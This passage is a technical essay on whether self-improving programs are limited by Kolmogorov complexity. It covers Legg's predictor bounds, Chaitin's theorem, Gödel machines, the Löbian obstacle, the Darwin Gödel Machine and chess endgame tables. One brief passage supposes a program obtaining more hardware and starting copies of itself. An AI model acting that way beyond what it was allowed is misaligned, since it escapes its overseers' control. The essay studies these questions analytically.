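In this example, nothing complex remains once the flips are over. Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), gives a stronger one. Suppose a sequence repeats the same million coin flips forever. Wherever one starts reading, the rest of the sequence still has a complexity of about a million bits. Legg's predictor looks for a description of the form "some opening bits, then a block that repeats", and tries short openings and blocks before long ones. Shortly after the second copy of the flips begins, the data have ruled out every shorter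 description, and the predictor makes no more errors. Its code is only a few lines long. Legg notes that a more elaborate program can learn every primitive recursive sequence, meaning every sequence that a program can generate using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start.

These predictors can be short because the sequence itself supplies the million bits. The sequence is external input, and a predictor's code need not contain anything the predictor can learn from it. If general predictors have to be complex, the reason must be something they cannot learn from the sequence.

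### A sequence that contradicts every guess

For any predictor, a program can generate a sequence on which every guess is wrong. For example, suppose a predictor guesses 0 first and then always guesses that the last bit will repeat. Its first guess is 0, so the sequence begins with 1. The predictor then guesses 1, so the next bit is 0. It then guesses 0, so the next bit is 1. The result is 101010…, a very simple sequence.

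Another simple predictor, which always guesses the opposite of the last bit, easily learns 101010…. But if its first guess is also 0, its own contrary sequence is 111111…, which the repeating predictor learns after one error. A combined predictor that follows whichever has made fewer errors so far, or the repeating one if they are tied, learns both sequences. However, it is wrong at every step on 1001 1001 1001….

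The general construction works for any predictor p:

1. Run p on the empty string and write the opposite of its guess.
2. Run p on everything written so far and write the opposite of its guess.
3. Repeat step 2 forever.

The program never gets stuck, because p halts on every string. It consists of the code for p and a few extra lines. If we use the shortest code that makes the same guesses as p, the contrary sequence ω satisfies

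K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c,

where K(p) is the complexity of the function that p computes and c is the length of the extra lines. So every predictor fails completely on some sequence that is at most slightly more complex than the predictor itself.

Giving probabilities instead of definite guesses doesn't protect a predictor, since the program can always write the bit that the predictor considers less likely. Leshem proves that for every computable predictor that gives probabilities, there is a computable sequence on which it makes at least N/3 errors on average over the first N bits, while another computable predictor makes none. The bound is N/3 because the proof calculates the probabilities only roughly. More precise calculation brings it arbitrarily close to N/2, the average number of errors from random guessing.

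### Putnam's argument against a universal learning machine

The philosopher Hilary Putnam used a similar construction in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap, who was looking for formal rules to determine how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, reduces the dispute to two conditions on a prediction method: it should eventually detect every computable pattern, and a program should be able to carry it out. No method meets both, because a program that can carry out the method can also generate a sequence that contradicts its predictions.

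Solomonoff induction, the ideal mixture of all programs' predictions, meets the first condition but not the second. Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008), in *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models*, explain why such mixtures are attractive. If the mixture includes the true hypothesis, the learner's total expected error over all time is at most the logarithm of one over that hypothesis's initial weight. When weights halve with each extra bit of description, this bound is proportional to the length of the true hypothesis. Legg and colleagues compare it to the number of bits a teacher would need to tell us the truth.

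The natural reply to Putnam is to approximate the ideal method. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* takes this approach, arguing against @atroyn that a short program can specify Solomonoff's method and a scheme for approximating it. Such programs exist, but as Sterkenburg points out, anyone using one must decide when to stop refining the approximation and make a prediction. If a program makes that decision, the whole procedure is an ordinary computable predictor, and it fails on a contrary sequence of about the same complexity.

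A program can approach the weights in Solomonoff's mixture from below, so running it longer never makes those estimates worse. The mixture's predictions, however, are ratios of these weights, and Sterkenburg uses a second contrary sequence to show that no program can approach the predictions from below. The estimated predictions eventually converge, but a later estimate can be worse than an earlier one. Sterkenburg concludes that every learning method people can use relies on assumptions that suit some data and not others. The short program in the reply to @atroyn may still predict very well, depending on which sequences it has to predict.

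### The lower bound

Legg's main theorem follows in three lines. Suppose a predictor p learns every sequence of complexity up to n.

1. By construction, p fails to learn its contrary sequence ω, so K(ω) must be greater than n.
2. The construction also gives K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c.
3. Therefore K(p) > n − c.

A predictor that learns every sequence with a complexity of up to a million bits must therefore have a complexity of almost a million bits itself. The theorem does not apply to predictors that learn only some complex sequences. For example, a predictor that always guesses 0 learns at least one sequence with a complexity of a million bits, but it fails on 111111….

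Each predictor fails on some sequence, and Legg proves that all short predictors can fail on the same one. For every n, there is a sequence that no predictor shorter than n bits can learn, and its complexity is only about n plus a logarithmic term. The proof extends the combination of two predictors above to all predictors shorter than n bits. At each step, a program picks the predictor with the fewest errors so far and writes the opposite of its guess. If one of these predictors made only 100 errors in total, for example, the program would never pick a predictor with more than 100 errors, yet the one it picks gains an error at every step. With finitely many predictors, that cannot go on forever.

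The theorem also covers agents that choose actions to earn rewards. An agent has to predict which actions will earn them, so Legg concludes that a very general computable agent must be complex for the same reason.

### A predictor that almost meets the bound

Legg also describes a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n and is hardly more complex than the theorem requires. It cannot simply run all programs of up to n bits, discard those whose output contradicts the data, and follow the first of the rest, because a program may write 50 bits that agree with the data and then run forever without writing a 51st. A predictor that waits for that bit never makes a guess, and one that gives up after a fixed time may reject a slow program that was right.

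Legg's solution is to build into the predictor the number h of programs of up to n bits that write forever. To guess the bit after the first k, the predictor runs all the programs in parallel until h of them have written k + 1 bits. When k is small, some of these h programs may later stop writing, and the predictor may make errors. Once k is large enough, only the programs that write forever get that far. These programs produce finitely many sequences, and any two different sequences first differ at some position. After the last of these positions, every program that still agrees with the data will keep agreeing with it.

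There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs of up to n bits, so h takes at most n + 1 bits to write, plus about 2 log₂(n + 1) bits to mark where it ends. For n = 1,000, the total is about 1,021 bits plus a constant. So the simplest predictor that learns to predict every sequence of complexity up to n has complexity between n and n + 2 log₂ n, apart from constants.

Almost all of these bits encode the number h. The rest of the code is short and is the same for every n. No program much shorter than n bits can print h, since it would give a predictor simpler than the lower bound allows. A fully general predictor of this kind therefore needs many bits of information about which short programs run forever, and the sequence it is predicting does not provide them.

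If Levin's Independence Postulate is right, external input would hardly help either. The postulate implies that nobody could find a number like h, which has a short mathematical definition, in coin flips, libraries or measurements.

### What a program without input can write

Legg's theorem combines easily with the non-increase bound. Suppose a program of complexity k receives no input and prints a predictor. The predictor's text has a complexity of at most k plus a constant, and so does the function it computes. If it learns every sequence of complexity up to n, then by Legg's theorem

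n ≤ k + c,

where c now covers the constants of both results. Later generations can raise the limit only by the logarithmic term in Mahoney's model. Thus a program of 10,000 bits cannot write a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity 20,000, and neither can its descendants, unless the constants are unusually large. A reader's comment on *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* joins the two results in this way, and adds that real predictors can also improve their own hardware. The combination is the strongest sound form of step 2.

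The complexity bound sets a ceiling, but a program may start far below it. For example, a parent that learns only sequences that settle on a single bit could write a child that learns every repeating sequence, and the child could write a grandchild that learns every primitive recursive one. Each generation learns everything its parent could and much more, yet all three programs probably fit in a few thousand bits. A closed program may be unable to reach the ceiling, because to get near it the program would have to contain something like h from the start. Legg also showed that, beyond some n, a given formal system cannot prove that any particular program can learn to predict all sequences up to complexity n.

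### Sequences with a time limit

The theorem depends on sequences that are extremely slow to compute. Legg shows this with a short predictor that learns every sequence for which some program, from some point on, needs fewer than 2ⁿ steps to reach the nth bit. After seeing n bits, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps, keeps those whose output matches the data, and uses the first of them to predict the next bit. As n grows, it eventually runs the right program for long enough. All earlier candidates either contradict the data or run too slowly at some point, so the predictor settles on the right one. The length of its code does not depend on the sequence.

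The known time limit replaces h. The predictor discards any program that has not produced the next bit within that limit, so it never has to decide whether to keep waiting.

The method is unusable in practice. After 50 bits of data, it must run about 2⁵¹ programs for 2⁵¹ steps each, or roughly 5 × 10³⁰ steps, to make one prediction. A machine running 10¹⁸ steps per second would need about 160,000 years. If the right program has 1,000 bits, the predictor does not run it until it has received 1,000 bits of data.

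The limit of 2ⁿ steps is already generous, and Legg notes that any growing computable function would also work, including 2 to the power of 2ⁿ. Only sequences whose computation exceeds every such limit again and again require complex predictors. The predictor's own contrary sequence falls outside the class that the predictor covers, because a program has to run the predictor to write the nth bit, which takes about 2²ⁿ steps.

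Leshem proves a related result with a stricter standard than eventual success. One computable predictor can match every primitive recursive forecaster on every sequence, even a random one, in the sense that any excess in its error rate shrinks towards zero. The predictor brings in the forecasters one at a time and gives more weight to those that have done well. No primitive recursive predictor can do this, because the sequence that contradicts its every prediction would also be primitive recursive. Primitive recursive programs can take extremely long to run, but Leshem explains that the same method also works for forecasters with a fixed limit on time or memory.

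In both cases the general predictor's code stays short, but it takes a long time to run. A short closed program could therefore output a predictor for every sequence that any physical device could generate, with a known time limit. Legg's lower bound gives no reason to think that predicting such sequences requires a complex program.

### Counting the time a predictor takes

Legg remarks that similar lower bounds hold for measures of complexity that include computing time. These bounds are consistent with the existence of the short brute-force predictor. Reversing a bit takes almost no time, so the contrary sequence takes barely longer to generate than the predictor takes to guess. If a predictor has 10,000 bits of code and needs one second per guess, a program with slightly more code, taking slightly over a second per bit, generates a sequence that the predictor fails to learn. To learn everything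 that such programs can generate, a predictor must have more code or, like the brute-force predictor, take more time.

This version of the theorem applies to sequences that real machines could produce, so it matters more in practice. But it gives less support to the three-step argument, because step 1 fails when complexity includes running time. A program can take a second to print a successor that spends a year on each guess. The successor's code may be only a few hundred bits, but it is far more complex than its parent by a measure that counts time, and it may learn sequences that its parent never could. The non-increase bound limits the successor's description length, but no similar bound limits its running time.

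The argument from Legg's theorem against self-improvement therefore has a weakness under either definition of complexity. If complexity means description length alone, step 1 holds, but the lower bound on predictors depends on sequences that nobody could generate. If complexity includes time, the lower bound covers feasible sequences, but a closed program can exceed its own complexity by giving its successor more time. Computing time is limited in practice, but by hardware and energy, not by information.

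### Averages and finite sequences

The theorem requires a predictor to learn every sequence up to a given complexity. A measure of average performance can give a very different result. In *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg defines an agent's universal intelligence as its expected reward summed over all computable environments, with each environment's weight halving for every extra bit of complexity. If a predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to 1,000, any sequence it fails to learn has a weight below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, though there are many such sequences and their weights add up. Legg knew of no theorem limiting how well a computable agent can score on this measure.

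The guarantee of failure also weakens when sequences have a finite length. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) compares a fixed computable predictor with a mixture that gives some weight to every computable sequence. Over H bits drawn from the mixture, the predictor needs on average at least

w H log₂(8/5) − 1

more bits to encode the data than the mixture does, where w is the weight of the sequence that contradicts the predictor. This grows without limit, so no computable predictor keeps up forever. But if w is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the expression stays negative until H exceeds about 1.5 × 2¹⁰⁰⁰ bits. The paper points out that its proof does not rule out good guarantees over a finite length, or for restricted kinds of environment.

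At the end of his 2006 paper, Legg suggests restricting both the sequences and the predictors, and considering how quickly a predictor learns. *Stringological sequence prediction II* (2026) takes this approach. It replaces Kolmogorov complexity with simpler measures of how much structure a sequence has, and looks for predictors whose number of mistakes is roughly proportional to such a measure. Each guess must take time at most polynomial in the size of the predictor's memory, which rules out brute force.

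A counting argument limits such predictors. *Stringological sequence prediction I* (2026) explains that the predictor's code, the positions of its mistakes and the correct symbols there are enough to reconstruct the whole sequence. A predictor can therefore make few mistakes on every sequence in a class only if the class is small enough for all its members to have short descriptions of this type. For example, suppose a class contains 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences of a million bits. Recording the position of a mistake takes about 20 bits, so the predictor must make at least about 50 mistakes on at least one sequence. The predictor's own code can still be short, because the corrections come from the data.

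## What a program can prove about its successor

A program that replaces itself with a worse one may be unable to undo the change, so a self-improving program needs good reason for each change. The safest reason would be a proof that the successor is better. The three-step argument often comes with the claim that eventually no more such proofs are possible. One source of that claim is Chaitin's theorem about what a fixed set of axioms can prove about Kolmogorov complexity.

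### Chaitin's theorem

A formal system is sound if everything it proves is true. For every sound formal system there is a number L such that the system cannot prove "K(x) exceeds L" for any string x. Chaitin (1971) added in *Computational Complexity and Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem* that K(x) does exceed L for almost all strings. If L is 11,000, for instance, fewer than one in 2⁹⁸⁸⁰⁰⁰ of the million-bit strings has K(x) at or below L. For every other million-bit string, "K(x) exceeds L" is true but the system cannot prove it.

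The proof resembles Shen's proof that no program computes K, but here a program searches for proofs. Suppose the system's proof checker takes 10,000 bits, and consider a program that does the following:

1. Go through all strings, shortest first, and run the checker on each as a possible proof.
2. Stop at the first valid proof of a statement of the form "K(x) exceeds 11,000", whatever x may be.
3. Print that x and halt.

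The program contains the 10,000-bit checker, the number 11,000 and some connecting code. A standard code for whole numbers writes 11,000 in about 22 bits, so the program has about 10,022 + c bits, where c is the length of the connecting code. If the search succeeded, the program would describe x in that many bits. If c is at most 978, that is no more than 11,000 bits, and the system would have proved something false. A sound system cannot do that, so the search runs forever.

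If the connecting code is longer, a higher threshold works. With c = 5,000 and a threshold of 16,000, the program has about 15,023 bits, which is again below the threshold. Some threshold always works, because raising it adds only a few bits to the program. Baez (2016), in *Surprises in Logic*, calls this limit a "complexity barrier" and stresses how low it is.

A program can get some way past the barrier by flipping coins. It can flip a coin a million times, record the result as x, and be almost certain that K(x) is at least 999,000, since the chance of a lower value is below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. It could then add "K(x) is at least 999,000" to its axioms. *The axiomatic power of Kolmogorov complexity* (Bienvenu, Romashchenko and colleagues, 2013) studies such random axioms. They make the system stronger, and the chance of ever adding a false one stays tiny, but they don't help prove any particular statement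 chosen beforehand, such as Goldbach's conjecture.

If more than one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of the possible axioms would each lead to a proof of the conjecture, at least one of those axioms must be true, because ordinary arithmetic proves that at most one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of the possible axioms is false. The conjecture therefore follows from ordinary arithmetic, without any coin flips. That proof has to go through all the possible axioms, however, and may be exponentially longer than a proof from a random axiom. Bienvenu and colleagues show that random axioms can make some proofs much shorter, unless NP and PSPACE, two classes of problems that most computer scientists believe to be different, are the same.

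### General predictors without a certificate

Legg proved a parallel theorem about prediction. For every sound formal system that can express the claim "program p learns to predict every sequence of complexity up to n", there is a number m such that the system proves no such claim for n above m.

Suppose again that the checker has 10,000 bits, and a program searches for a proof that some predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to 20,000. The program needs about 10,023 bits plus a constant. If it found a proof and printed the predictor, the predictor's complexity would be at most that length. But Legg's lower bound implies that a predictor this general has a complexity of nearly 20,000, so the search cannot succeed if the checker is sound. Chaitin's theorem gives the same result. A system strong enough to follow the proof of the lower bound could turn a proof that a predictor p learns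 every sequence of complexity up to n into a proof that K(p) exceeds n − c, which the theorem rules out for large n.

Legg estimates that the limit m is on the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices of the formal system and the reference machine. Predictors above the limit still exist. Legg constructed one that contains h, the number of programs of up to n bits that write forever. Anyone can write out a version for each possible value of h, and one of these versions learns every sequence of complexity up to n. When n is above the limit, though, no proof in the formal system identifies that version.

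Legg infers from this that the development of very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. Experiments cannot certify such a predictor either, because it may make any finite number of errors before it stops making them, and no finite test can confirm that it will stop.

### The argument against improvement by proof

Together, the theorems suggest that, past some limit, a self-improving program reasoning from fixed axioms cannot prove that its successor is more complex or learns a wider range of sequences. If so, it must then stop improving or accept changes that it cannot verify.

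Chaitin's theorem adds little when the program is closed, because the non-increase bound already rules out a successor that is more complex by more than a constant. The theorem matters when the successor really is more complex, which takes external input or an enormous number of generations. For example, a program that stores a day of sensor data in its successor may raise the complexity by billions of bits, but it cannot prove that the successor's complexity exceeds the theorem's limit L.

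Adding axioms seems an obvious remedy, and how much it would help depends on what L measures.

### Whether the limit measures the strength of the axioms

Chaitin (1974) proposed measuring the difficulty of proving a theorem by the number of bits of axioms it requires. In a later paper, he wrote that "if one has ten pounds of axioms and a twenty-pound theorem", the theorem does not follow from the axioms. On this reading, the complexity of the axioms measures their power, and L reflects that complexity. A self-improving program would then need more complex axioms to certify a more complex successor.

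Michiel van Lambalgen criticised this reading in 1989. Between Peano arithmetic and the much stronger set theory that mathematicians usually use, there are infinitely many systems of increasing strength with the same limit. Nobody knew whether set theory's limit was higher than arithmetic's. Raatikainen (1998), in *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, went further and argued that both halves of the reading are false.

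More complex axioms can be weaker. A huge, irregular list of equations such as 5 = 5 and 83 = 83 is very complex, but it is weaker than the single axiom that everything equals itself. The limit does not depend on the complexity of the axioms either. Adding any number of complicated definitions to a system makes its axioms more complex but lets it prove nothing new about the old concepts, so the limit stays the same.

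According to Raatikainen, the limit instead depends on the smallest program that never halts but that the system cannot prove never halts. As long as the system cannot rule out that this program will print x, it cannot prove that the complexity of x exceeds the program's size. This account needs a small repair, because a system that cannot prove that a program never halts may still be able to prove that it never prints a given x. For example, if a program searches for a contradiction in the system and prints 0 on finding one, the system can prove that it never prints 1 but not that it never halts. Bienvenu and colleagues describe a program that avoids this problem. It never halts, but for every string x, arithmetic is consistent with the assumption that it prints x. If this program has k bits, arithmetic cannot prove that any string has a complexity above k.

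Which program comes first depends on how programs are numbered, which is a matter of convention. Raatikainen, who measures complexity by a program's place in the numbering, constructs a numbering in which the limit for set theory is zero. Program 0 searches for a proof in set theory that some string has complexity greater than zero, and prints that string if it finds one. The string would then have complexity zero, contradicting the proof, so the search never succeeds. Every weaker sound system, down to Robinson arithmetic, has the same limit under this numbering. Another numbering gives the low numbers to programs that obviously do nothing, which lets a system prove that a specific string is vastly more complex than the system's own axioms.

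Raatikainen admits that these numberings are bizarre, but another example does not depend on them. Suppose Robinson's weak arithmetic has a lower limit than second-order arithmetic, which is more than strong enough for all ordinary mathematics. Adding a finite list of true statements that particular small programs never halt can raise the weak system's limit above that of second-order arithmetic, yet the enlarged system still proves hardly any mathematics.

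According to Raatikainen, Chaitin's proof gives an upper bound on the lowest limit, and readers mistook that bound for the lowest limit itself. In the example above, a 10,000-bit checker has a lowest limit of at most about 11,000. The lowest limit may be much smaller, and no general method can find it, because such a method would solve the halting problem.

Chaitin's reading still has some support. Bienvenu and colleagues prove that adding every true statement of the form "K(x) exceeds n" to arithmetic would be enough to prove every true universal statement, meaning any claim that all whole numbers have some property a program can check. One such axiom for each n is enough if the strings are specially chosen, but the corresponding axioms for most strings leave the system weak. *Revisiting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem* (Porter, 2021) uses these results in a new defense of Chaitin's claims.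 But a program has no way to find the special strings, and Levin's work on completing arithmetic suggests that coin flips will not supply them. The more important lesson for self-improvement is Raatikainen's point that we can infer little about what else a program can prove from a low limit on its proofs about complexity.

### Improvements with proofs

A program can prove many useful statements about its successor, the simplest being upper bounds on complexity. To prove that K(x) is at most 5,000, it only needs to run a 5,000-bit program that prints x and record the run. *Are random axioms useful?* (2011) notes that statements of this form are provable whenever they are true. So a program can prove that its successor has a short description if one exists, but it cannot prove that a sufficiently complex successor has none.

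The same applies to any task with a stated time limit. If a successor solves 300 of 500 test problems within an hour and a checker can verify the answers, the record of the run proves it. A parent can also prove statements about infinitely many inputs, for example that a new sorting routine always gives the same result as the old one and never takes more than a certain number of steps. Such general statements can be true but unprovable, but Chaitin's theorem gives no reason to expect that of a particular faster routine.

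Even the limit on predictors has a large exception. Legg's short predictor for sequences computable within a known time limit comes with an ordinary proof that it works, so a parent program could find the proof and install the predictor, knowing exactly which sequences it covers. The predictors that can't be certified are those that must also handle sequences far too slow for anyone to compute.

### The Gödel machine

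*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a self-improving program designed around proofs of usefulness. The Gödel machine starts with a problem solver, which may be poor, and a proof searcher. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, known properties of its environment, and a utility function. The utility is usually the total reward expected over the rest of the machine's lifetime, after allowing for the resources used by computation.

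The Gödel machine's proof searcher looks for a program that rewrites the machine, paired with a proof of what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem, which states that running the rewriting program now gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is. The machine runs the rewriting program only after the searcher finds such a proof, and the program may change anything, including the searcher. The searcher tests short programs that write proofs, because a short program can write a very long proof. These programs can extend a proof only by adding an axiom or applying a valid rule, so they cannot introduce an incorrect step.

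Schmidhuber shows that such a rewrite is the best available choice, relative to the axioms and the initial search method. If the machine leaves its code alone, it keeps searching and may find a better rewrite later. The utility of waiting already includes that possibility, so a proof that rewriting now is better also shows that waiting is worse.

The target theorem does not involve complexity. A successor could have higher utility because it is faster, and it could be simpler than its parent. Chaitin's limit therefore does not stop a Gödel machine, but Gödel's related incompleteness theorem does restrict it, because some useful rewrites may have no proof from the machine's axioms. The machine has to ignore these rewrites, as well as any whose proofs it cannot find in the time and memory it has. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, people cannot do much either.

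People adopt most improvements without a proof. Proving that a change will help is difficult in practice because the axioms must describe the environment well enough to settle the question. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that writes code with the help of a language model. Whether a tool for running tests helps this program depends on the model's training and on the task, and a tool designed for one setup may confuse the model in another. No formal axioms capture how a model will respond to a new tool.

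### Trusting a successor's proofs

A machine that acts on proofs faces another difficulty when its successor will also act on proofs. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) analyses this problem. Suppose a parent acts only after proving in a formal system F that the action serves its goal, and it considers switching on a successor that follows the same rule with the same F. The parent cannot check the successor's future actions one by one, since a parent that could foresee them all would hardly need the successor. So it has to reason in general terms that the successor will act only on proofs in F, that whatever F proves is true, and that the successor's actions will therefore serve the goal.

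The trouble is the premise that whatever F proves is true. By Löb's theorem, F can prove "if F proves S, then S is true" only for statements S that it already proves. The theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system of sufficient strength proves its own consistency:

1. Suppose F proves "if F proves S, then S is true", and add "S is false" to F as an axiom.
2. The enlarged system proves that F does not prove S. This amounts to proving that the enlarged system is itself consistent.
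3. By Gödel's result, the enlarged system must then be inconsistent. So "S is false" contradicts F, which means that F proves S.

If F contained the premise for every S, it would prove every statement, including false ones. A parent that uses F can therefore trust its successor only about actions that the parent has already proved good itself.

A parent can use stronger axioms than its successor. For example, a parent that uses F together with the statement that F is sound can trust a successor that uses F alone. But that successor can trust only a successor with still weaker axioms, so the axioms weaken with each generation. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two known ways to construct an infinite sequence of agents in which every agent can justify switching on the next and none falls below a chosen strength. The paper also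 offers its own solution and suggests that a machine might forbid changes to certain parts of its code.

This obstacle is unrelated to complexity, since it arises even if the successor is an exact copy of its parent. Chaitin's limit, by contrast, applies even to strings that do nothing. Trusting the successor without reasons does not solve the problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the opposite failure, the procrastination paradox, in which an agent that trusts its future self without grounds can put off a task forever because at every moment it expects to do the task later.

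Two lines of work try to avoid the obstacle by changing the form of reasoning. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when an agent can reason about itself, and presents two that do not. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Its agents maximise expected utility. One result concerns an agent that chooses its entire plan of behaviour in advance, and assumes that only outward behaviour affects how well the agent does. Every plan that involves self-modification then has an equivalent that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

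Demski and colleagues call this result unsatisfying, because an agent that decides everything at once never has to trust a later decision. They describe their theorems as sketches. The results concern whether an agent would keep its present way of deciding, which matters for safety, but do not address whether it could find a better one.

### Testing instead of proving

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof of usefulness with a test. It starts with a single coding agent, a Python program that calls a language model and gives it two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The system modifies this program and keeps the language model fixed.

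Each round has four stages:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with high scores and few working children are more likely to be chosen, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. It adds the feature to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts a set of programming tasks, starting with ten. Stronger children get more tasks. Any child that still runs and can edit code enters the archive.

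The archive compensates for the loss of the Gödel machine's guarantee. A program that accepts only changes that raise its score immediately can get stuck, because a change that leads to later gains may lower the score at first. In the main run, the best agent's lineage included two agents that scored below their parents.

After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python software projects. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14 to 38 percent on the 50 tasks used during the run, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. A high score on a few tasks does not guarantee the same score on others. When a system keeps the best of many agents on a small set of tasks, part of the winner's lead is usually luck or a fit to those particular tasks.

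Most of the gain was real, however, since it carried over to conditions that played no part in the selection. When the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the language model, the original agent solved 19 percent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5 percent. With o3-mini, a model from another company, the figures were 23 and 33 percent. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9 percent of the Polyglot tasks, twice as many as the original. The gain was smaller for the agent that had evolved on Polyglot, which solved 24.5 percent of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20 percent for the original.

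Two comparisons suggest that both self-modification and the archive mattered. When only the original agent made changes, progress slowed after the early rounds. When the system always continued from the latest agent instead of choosing from the archive, one bad change made later improvements harder.

The changes were modest. Agents learned to view files by line, replace short passages instead of whole files, and make several attempts at a task, with a model choosing the best one. The tests showed which changes worked but contained no design for a better editing tool, so the ideas came largely from what the language model had already learned. Under the non-increase bound, this knowledge counts as information the starting program already had. The process used no proofs about complexity or usefulness.

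A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and the procedure for choosing parents and keeping the archive was fixed. Later systems relax some of these restrictions. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that one of them, Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues assume that an agent that scores higher on coding tasks is also better at improving its own code, because improving its code is a coding task. But an agent can score well and still produce poor descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore guides its search by a measure of how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes this machine as an approximation to Schmidhuber's ideal.

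## Why description length is a poor measure of capability

Step 2 of the three-step argument is that a more capable program must be more complex. This step turns a limit on complexity into a limit on capability. Legg's theorem supports it for predictors that learn every sequence up to a given complexity, but it is false for most other tasks. A program can perform worse after its complexity rises by a million bits, or improve enormously with almost no change in complexity. For example, the agents of the Darwin Gödel Machine became much better at programming after a few small changes to their tools.

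### Complexity without capability

Noise has the highest Kolmogorov complexity of any data of its length, but a million random bits run as a program will almost certainly do nothing useful.

A defender of step 2 could reply that it concerns the function a program computes, which noise in a comment doesn't change. But errors do change the function. For example, there are a million possible problems for a program that multiplies two whole numbers below 1,000, and the code for doing them correctly takes perhaps a few hundred bits. A second program could add 1 to the right answer for each problem where a coin flip came up heads. Any program that gives the same answers must contain the record of the flips, so the function has a complexity of about a million bits, and it gets about half the problems wrong. Deleting the record would correct every error and lower the complexity by almost a million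 bits, and the program could do that without external input.

Random changes usually add more complexity to a program than deliberate ones. *Complexity and Intelligence* gives the example of someone making a few million random changes to a simulation of evolving organisms. The complexity of the whole simulation rises sharply, because an exact description would have to list them all. If a short rule for improving the organisms had determined the changes, the description would only need to include that rule.

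Capability can also grow through copying alone, as in McCabe's example of a billion identical PCs, which are hardly more complex than one. Suppose one PC can test a billion keys per second. It would need about 585 years to try all 2⁶⁴ keys of a 64-bit cipher, while a billion PCs would need about 18 seconds. Not every task divides this easily, but a program that obtains more hardware and starts copies of itself can become far more capable without becoming noticeably more complex.

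### Chess endgame tables

A chess endgame table lists every legal position with a given set of pieces and its result if both sides play perfectly. In 2018, Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man finished a set for up to seven pieces, counting the kings. As revoof reported in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, on the chess site Lichess, seven pieces have 423,836,835,667,331 legal positions, and the tables take up 18.4 terabytes. A program that consults them never turns a win into a draw or a draw into a loss. In one position, Black can hold out for 1,034 half-moves before White makes a winning capture.

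The tables contain about 147 trillion bits, but the rules of chess determine every one of them. A generator program works them out backwards from checkmate:

1. Number all the positions with a given set of pieces, for each side to move, and mark every checkmate as lost for the side to move.
2. Mark a position as won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. Mark a position as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
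4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they mark nothing new. All remaining positions are draws.

A capture leads to a position with fewer pieces, so the generator must build the smaller tables first. Promoting a pawn to a queen leads to a position with fewer pawns, so the tables without pawns come before the tables with one pawn, and so on.

De Man described his generator in the forum thread *endgame table generation*, which Gomboc started. For tables without pawns, the program turns each position into an index number and stores one byte for it. Two kings can stand in 462 ways, if mirrored arrangements count as one, and each further piece can stand on 64 squares. A table with seven different pieces, including the kings, therefore needs 462 × 64⁵ bytes for each side to move, or almost a terabyte for both. Generators can use less memory when a table includes several pieces of the same kind. Guo had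 one machine with 384 threads and more than a terabyte of memory, plus a second machine, and the work took five months.

The code that generates the tables is tiny compared with the tables themselves. *End-Game Table Bases* (Muller 2006) includes a generator for up to five pieces without pawns that fits on a few printed pages. De Man's is longer because it also handles pawns, compression and the rule that allows a draw after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move. Even if we allow it a million characters, the Kolmogorov complexity of the tables is at most eight million bits plus a constant, or about one eighteen-millionth of their size on disk. Specialised compression had already reduced the tables to about 0.35 bits per position, so file size can be a very poor guide to Kolmogorov complexity even when people have tried hard to make the file small.

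Suppose a closed chess program contains the generator but no tables, and has one second to choose each move. It will misplay many difficult endings. It then runs the generator and writes a successor with the tables attached. The successor plays every ending with up to seven pieces perfectly and needs only a fraction of a second to look up a move. By the non-increase bound, its complexity exceeds the original program's by at most a constant. The improvement took five months of computing and 18.4 terabytes of storage.

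Extending a complete chess endgame tablebase from seven pieces to eight would change a single number in its description. According to the Lichess article *Op1*, there are about 3.8 × 10¹⁶ legal eight-piece positions, some 90 times as many as with seven. Lichess has a partial eight-piece tablebase that covers about 1.3 percent of them in about 69 terabytes, and it does not expect a complete one soon. The obstacle is computing and storage, since the rules of chess already provide the information needed to specify the complete tablebase.

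### AlphaZero after one game and after 10²⁰ games

A reader's comment on *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* applies the same reasoning to a program that learns. AlphaZero starts with the rules of a game and random weights, which it adjusts by playing against itself. The comment compares AlphaZero after one game with AlphaZero after 10²⁰ games. The training code and random seed are the same, so the descriptions of the two versions differ only in the number of games, which takes a few characters to write. Yet the first version plays Go almost at random, and the second would be extremely strong.

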